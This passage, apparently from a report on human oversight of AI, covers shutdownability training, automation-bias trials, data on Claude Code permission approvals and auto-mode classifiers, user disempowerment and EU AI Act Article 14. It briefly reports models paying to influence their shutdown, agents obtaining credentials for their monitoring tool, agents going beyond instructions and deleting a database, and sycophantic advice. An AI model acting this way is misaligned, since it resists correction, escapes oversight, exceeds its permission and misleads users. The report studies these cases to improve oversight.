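*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) also applies Thornley's method, DReST, to several language models. According to the team's post of the same name on the forum LessWrong, they then tested four models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could pay to influence when it would shut down. The share of answers that chose to pay was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where the models had little to gain. This early evidence is encouraging, but a reduction of that size is no guarantee, and choosing an option in a test is much simpler than running a company's software for a day.

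Nayebi criticizes the usual methods for merging every aim into a single score, because nothing then ensures that obedience outweighs helpfulness when the two conflict. Until developers can ensure this, they need a stop that works without the model's cooperation, such as Carey's small, verified module. Training still matters with such a stop, because a capable agent may find a way to reach it, as OpenAI's agents did when they obtained credentials for its monitoring tool.

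## Experiments on people who follow wrong AI advice

In the off-switch game, a machine gains by deferring to a person only if that person can tell a good action from a bad one. Several research groups have tested this ability by giving people AI advice with deliberate errors. In the largest set of experiments, people who consulted the AI followed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers. Its correct answers also helped them a lot, so telling people to trust AI less could make their decisions worse.

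### Doctors advised by a faulty chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference works. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

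Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5 and 76.1 percent. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a clinical trial database, the diagnosis score gave half marks for a reasonable alternative, so some of the lost points may reflect second-best diagnoses rather than clearly wrong ones.

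The averages probably understate the errors' effect, because three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If the planted errors affected only the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points.

The trial cannot show that AI advice made the physicians perform worse, because both groups had it. Half of the recommendations in the group given flawed advice were wrong, far more than a doctor would normally see. That could make the results look worse than they would in practice, but frequent errors might also have made the physicians more cautious. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the course helped, although the course clearly did not give full protection.

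Long experience gives only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The product did not exist, so the study measured how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how they work with a particular tool.

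### Cognitive surrender

Unlike the Lahore trial, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included a comparison group that worked without AI. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as with a calculator.

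Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Each answer came with a short explanation.

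The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation would help. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the comparison. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Group | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
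|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the chatbot's correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answers without it. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, since it compares people who had the faulty chatbot with people who had none.

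The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who had it scored about 51 percent on average, slightly better than working alone. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy, by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 100. Confidence did not fall noticeably among those who had received more wrong answers. This rise in confidence matters more for oversight than the small change in average score, because a person who feels surer after consulting an AI is less likely to look for a mistake.

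Incentives and feedback improved people's performance with and without the chatbot. After opening the chat, people rejected 42.3 percent of wrong answers when they had incentives and feedback, compared with 20.0 percent when they did not. But with wrong advice, the motivated group still scored 18.7 points lower than it did alone, while the group without incentives scored 11.7 points lower. Each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between those two gaps may be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation narrowed the gap. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped.

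A second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People under the limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Their accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the chatbot was right. A person approving an agent's steps one after another may be in a similar position.

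Across all the experiments, which involved 1,372 people, participants who opened the chat and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7 percent of the time, and the rest of the time they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, were less likely to follow it.

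Trick puzzles are a narrow test, and wrong answers harmed nobody. The experiments also covered a single session, so they do not show whether people would learn over months which answers to doubt. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

### Colonoscopy without the tool

Regular use might also weaken a person's own skill, as Bainbridge argued for plant operators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations. The software detects shapes in video and is not generative AI. It was then active on some days and switched off on others.

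The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 after it. The 19 doctors had practiced for an average of 27.6 years and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

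A fall of six points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre, in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that clinicians with 27 years of experience would lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

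Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the decline in the detection rate remained. They could not adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no data on it. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, which would be expected if its first three months were unusually good and the later three were ordinary.

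Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the software active, more than on the days without it but less than the 28.4 percent they had found before they had the software. Either the software had made them less attentive even while it was running, or something else had reduced detection on all days. The study does not show which explanation is right.

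A control group would help show how much of the six-point fall was due to the software. If the rate at similar clinics that never had the software had fallen from 28 to 23 percent over the same winter, the software would account for only about one point of the six. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work for one period with the tool and one without it, in random order.

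Later evidence is mixed. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. The evidence that doctors benefit while using the software looks stronger. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where doctors of every skill level found more adenomas with AI. A clinic that removed its software to protect its doctors' skill would probably miss more adenomas in the meantime.

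### When people should follow the AI more

Accepting most of an AI's answers is sensible if the AI is much better at the task than its user. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83 percent of the time on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

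Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that the hard cases numbered 304 and that physicians without references solved 22 percent. Park also reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, while the study used generalists. Each generalist worked alone, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The comparison therefore reveals little about how a good hospital would perform on its hardest cases, but it is more relevant to a patient who can see only a general practitioner. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

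None of the physicians in this comparison saw the AI's advice, so the study did not test whether they could supervise it. It does show the risk of careless overrides, because a generalist who replaced every MAI-DxO diagnosis with their own would cut the success rate on the hard cases from 83 to 36 percent.

In one experiment, physicians who had access to a language model gained only a small part of its possible benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared them with physicians who had only conventional resources. Among the 50 participants, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The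 physicians who had access to it may have rejected good advice, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

Some people in the puzzle experiments also relied on the AI too little. When Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right, people with access to it solved only 71 percent of the puzzles, mainly because many never opened the chat.

Doctors do not always copy what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial with real patients in which a chatbot assisted some consultations. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot and did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale. It does not show that they would have caught a mistake, because the researchers compared the style and content of the notes, not how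 the physicians responded to errors.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. It also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Most of the experiments predated today's chatbots, but the trial by Goh and colleagues fits the pattern. More recent results are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors receive training or the AI is part of a collaborative procedure.

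### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A competent reviewer can make a good AI's results less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 errors but also overturns 5 percent of its right answers. That makes 45 right answers wrong, so the final total is 900 + 30 − 45 = 885 correct, fewer than without the review. If the reviewer overturns only 2 percent of the right answers, 18 are lost and the total is 912.

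The break-even point is 30 right answers overturned, or 3.3 percent of the 900. More generally, let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review increases the number of correct results only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *w* × *a*

For review to help, *c* has to be more than nine times *w* when the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and more than 99 times *w* when it is right 99 percent of the time. The reviewer who raised the total from 900 to 912 would lower a 99 percent accurate AI's total from 990 correct cases to about 973, because there would be only ten errors to correct and 990 right answers to change by mistake. Similarly, a more confident agent in the off-switch game needed a more reliable supervisor.

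Participants in the first experiment by Shaw and Nave overrode 20.2 percent of the wrong answers they received and 7.3 percent of the right ones. At those rates, people using an AI that was right in 900 of 1,000 cases would turn about 66 right answers into wrong ones and correct at most 20 wrong ones. Even the group with incentives and feedback would turn about 70 right answers into wrong ones and correct at most 42. These figures are only illustrative, because people might well override a more reliable AI less often.

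Review therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell errors from right answers. A reviewer who is willing to disagree but overturns right and wrong answers at the same rate would make the final answers less accurate whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

Counting correct cases leaves out how serious each mistake is. A reviewer who spoils 45 harmless decisions about appointment times but prevents 30 fatal doses is well worth having. An organisation should weigh errors by their seriousness before it decides where to put its reviewers, and it should measure both how often reviewers correct the AI's mistakes and how often they spoil its correct decisions. Many organisations could find out how often their staff override an AI, but that number is useful only if they also know how often the staff were right.

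### Remedies

#### Training and explanations

European law expects people who oversee high-risk AI to remain aware of automation bias, but warning doctors about the bias does not tell them which of six recommendations is wrong. The Lahore physicians' course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they still lost points when its advice contained planted errors.

A persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that showing an AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A useful explanation would therefore make checking easier, for example by linking a diagnosis to the laboratory result it depends on, so that the doctor can look at the result instead of judging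 how plausible the text sounds.

#### Confidence displays

There is better evidence for telling people how reliable a particular answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

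So the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either might have produced the effect. The display relies on the other models to detect errors. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong diagnosis, which may be worse than no light.

A display like this can nevertheless improve the results of review by directing people to the doubtful cases. In the earlier example, the AI gave 900 right answers and the reviewer overturned 5 percent of them. Suppose a rating flags 160 cases, including 60 of the 100 errors, and the reviewer checks only those. At the same rates as before, the reviewer corrects 18 errors and spoils 5 right answers, for a total of 913. The same reviewer, with no more skill, now improves on the AI's result while checking less than a sixth of the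 cases.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who writes down an answer before reading the AI's has an independent opinion to compare with it and can see where they disagree, whereas someone who reads the AI's answer first may never form a different view. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept advice, among the remedies that future studies could examine.

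The method takes time, and it can lead people to reject correct advice if they cling to their own first answer. A generalist who did this on the hard cases in Microsoft's study would usually keep a wrong diagnosis. When the person and the AI disagree, neither answer should therefore be accepted automatically, and the disagreement should lead to a further check, such as another test or a colleague's opinion. The method makes most sense for rare, serious decisions.

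#### Planted errors

An employer can insert cases with known answers into the normal flow of work and check how reviewers handle them. The researchers in Lahore used this method to measure automation bias, but using it routinely could also reduce the bias. In ordinary work, people often learn only much later, or never, whether they were right to accept an AI's answer. With a planted case, the employer can tell them immediately. Shaw and Nave's results support this indirectly, since people who received immediate feedback along with payment rejected about twice as many wrong answers.

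The planted cases should include right answers as well as wrong ones. If a company tests its reviewers only with wrong answers, they can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With 50 wrong and 50 right answers spread over a month, the company can estimate both rates in the formula. It must also prevent planted errors from taking effect, for instance by keeping the test cases out of the system that issues prescriptions or payments.

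Reviewers need to be able to disagree with an AI safely. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that experts could find it less risky to agree with an AI than to overrule it and possibly have to defend that decision.

#### Practice without the tool

After the Polish colonoscopy study, experts called for regular practice without AI, The Decoder reported. The idea is reasonable, and Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. But the experts' call is not a test of whether such practice preserves skill, and the study gives a reason for caution. After the software was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, 648 out of 1,382. If they did lose skill, that much practice did not prevent it.

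Practice may work better when somebody checks the results. A clinic that records detection rates on days without the software can see a decline and respond with coaching or more time per patient. The same records would show how well the clinic could manage if the supplier withdrew the software.

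## Usage records: how people approve, interrupt and follow Claude

Experiments with planted errors show how people check AI output for an hour or so while researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use can show whether people check it any better in their own work. Most published records come from Anthropic, which is studying its own product and earns more when customers give Claude more to do. It also uses Claude to classify most of the data, and outsiders cannot inspect the private conversations behind its figures. However, some of its findings reflect poorly on Claude, and independent researchers have studied some of the same questions.

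### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. Some comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The rest is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Claude.

Claude Code's default at the time was to ask the user before each action, but users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile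 rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it requested approval for an action.

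Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies may not count clarifications in the same way. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the agent to ask when it should.

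### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93 percent of permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A rate that high is possible even when people read every request, because most requests are for routine steps such as running a test. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 10 of them would do damage. A careful reviewer refuses those 10, along with 20 that are merely unhelpful. A tired reviewer refuses 30 at random and will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97 percent of the requests. The tired reviewer has what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

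To tell the two apart, someone who has not seen the users' decisions would have to judge which requests were dangerous, then count how many of those the users refused. It would also help to know how long each request stayed on screen and whether people refuse fewer dangerous requests as a session goes on.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own files. Anthropic also published the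 experiment to justify a product change that made approvals less common.

Other studies found similar behavior. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the original request. Rules that users had written in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than case-by-case review did.

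Most of the 97 percent are therefore probably harmless requests, and fatigue probably explains why many of the dangerous ones get through. In the off-switch game, a machine gains nothing by deferring to a person who always approves, and a reviewer who catches one in twenty dangerous commands comes close to always approving.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A "don't ask again" button treats them that way. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either clicked this button for commands on their computer or used a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

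The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do object when asked about the direction of the work.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic interprets the increase in both automatic approval and interruption as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A more worrying interpretation is that people tire of approving actions, stop requiring approval and gradually lose control of the work.

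Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A message from someone who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more than twice as often as novices' by the strictest measure. People who delegate more can therefore also be those who know the subject better. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code.

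But the increase in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic plotted both trends against experience, which does not show that the people who approve automatically also interrupt. Most interruptions could come from sessions where users still approve each step, while nobody watches the sessions with automatic approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped earlier.

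Interruptions also partly replace refusals. If a turn contains five permission requests and the user has a 3 percent chance of refusing each, about 14 percent of turns will include a refusal. If that user then switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9 percent of turns, they are intervening less often than before. In 32 percent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; danger was not among the common reasons.

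In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, nearly all of it from products other than Claude Code. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, sensible reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Counting the defects found later would help show which explanation is right.

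People seem to lose little by giving up step-by-step approval if it catches as little as Anthropic's experiment suggests. Watching an agent and interrupting it is a good way to keep its work on course, but there is little reason to expect this to prevent sudden damage. Lemkin's database, for example, was gone before he looked. A 45-minute turn may also be too long to watch, since Bainbridge says people can keep watching a process where little happens for only about half an hour.

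Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the roughly one million actions in its customer sample were irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions for which an interruption afterwards would be too late.

Anthropic advises governments to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. Its results support the advice against requiring approval, but the advice about monitoring still needs to be tested in an experiment like the one with the paid testers, with people who watch the agent instead of approving its steps.

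### Handing approvals to a second model

In August 2026 Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers in "auto mode", in which a second model handles most approvals instead of the user. It reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The tired testers stopped only six of those it would have let through, so using both would have blocked only 943.

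Those commands were meant to be obvious, though. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The agent and its reviewer also come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. They may do this better if they see no other requests.

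### Conversations that could mislead people

When someone asks Claude whether to leave a partner, Claude doesn't ask for permission to act, so the only check is the person's own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tried to study that judgement in ordinary conversations. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work, which would distort their beliefs. It might lead them to put salary above the creative work they care about, which would distort their values. Or it might write a cover letter that misrepresents their motives, and they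 might send it unchanged. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered.

The sample consisted of about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential to disempower the user, not confirmed harm, as none, mild, moderate or severe. Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected would be mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe.

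The table gives approximate rates. For severe cases, it also gives daily counts for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a number that Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
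| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

The counts are of conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. One conversation can appear in more than one row, so the counts do not add up to a total. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

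The severe rates are rough because severe cases are rare, so small errors matter. A rate of 1 in 6,000 is about 167 conversations in a million. If the model wrongly rated just 100 harmless conversations in a million as severe, most of those 167 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the model could still rate many moderate conversations as severe.

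### Regretted messages and favourable ratings

In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote in ways that went against their own values. Typically, they had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then came back upset. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The messages had led to arguments, rejection and blocked numbers. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 18,000 cases daily.

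In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it, and most of them expressed no regret.

The effects of moral verdicts are harder to trace. Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users they should leave, and some users apparently ended relationships on that basis. But the December sample contained no detected case of a user adopting such a verdict and later recognising that it did not reflect their own values.

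Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted on advice or verdicts that conflicted with their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief.

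A thumbs-up is therefore a poor guide to whether advice was good for the person. Developers who train on such ratings risk rewarding the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic's training also uses a model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

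Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more frequent in the rated sample over the year. The cause could be a change in the models, in the users, or in which conversations people choose to rate.

### What transcripts cannot show

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for people who acted on what Claude wrote are probably too low, because transcripts don't show what people do afterward unless they tell Claude. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending a friendship. The transcript doesn't show whether she sent the message or rewrote it, or how the friend replied. If she regrets it a month later and never tells Claude, the study won't count her regret.

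However, regret does not prove that Claude made things worse. People also regret messages they write alone, and without Claude she might have sent a harsher one. The study has no comparison group of people who faced similar decisions without AI. It also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot distinguish one bad evening from a year of dependence or from the kind of attachment some users felt to GPT-4o.

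Interviews and controlled trials can answer some of these questions. Sharma and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people became less willing to repair a real conflict after talking to a sycophantic model. They also cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that sustained use of AI had no discernible long-term benefit for well-being. According to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, people also "readily follow" personal advice from AI.

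## European law on human oversight and automated decisions

Most people in Anthropic's usage records could ignore Claude's advice without explaining themselves to anyone. A bank employee whose software recommends refusing a loan may not have that freedom, and the applicant has even less say. Two European laws address this. The AI Act of 2024 requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system can stop it and reject its advice, but these oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has bound banks and employers since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

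### Article 14 of the AI Act, point by point

Article 14 addresses the provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market under their own name. A provider may have trained the model or built a product on somebody else's. It must make effective oversight possible while the system is in use, by building in controls, by telling the deployer which ones to set up, or both. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

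- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Point (a) requires more than an accuracy figure. If a provider tells a bank that its software judged 94 percent of past applications correctly, a loan officer still needs to know which kinds of application it got wrong. If the errors were mostly in applications from self-employed people with irregular incomes, the officer should check those files first.

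Point (b) is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness, and even training did not fully protect the physicians in the Lahore trial. A provider might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, which would do little to help someone with ninety files to finish by evening.

Point (c) mentions interpretation tools. For a conventional credit score, such a tool might show how much each item of data raised or lowered the result. A language model's explanation of its own output is only more generated text, so links to the bank statements behind each claim would be more useful.

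Point (d) covers rejecting the system's output, and point (e) covers stopping the system. An override usually affects one case, while a stop affects every case the system is handling. The word "reverse" in point (d) also implies that the organisation can undo an output it has already acted on, for example by reopening an application after sending a refusal letter.

Engineers also apply the idea of a safe state, as in point (e), to factory machines. If someone kills software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, calls may sit in a queue that nobody is reading. A stop that met the requirement would first send all calls to human dispatchers in order of arrival. Summer Yue's agent seems to have been designed to halt only after finishing its current round of work. An agent like that would be hard to reconcile with point (e) if it did high-risk work.

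Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and risk management. A provider therefore cannot sell an unreliable system and rely on the customer's staff to catch its mistakes.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act's most concrete oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems are usually not generative AI, but the rule is an example of a precise oversight duty.

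The second person helps more if the two reviewers check each match "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in twenty-five. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate stays near one in five. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on keeping reviewers independent.

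The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the check may be missing where a mistake is most serious.

### What Article 26 adds for deployers

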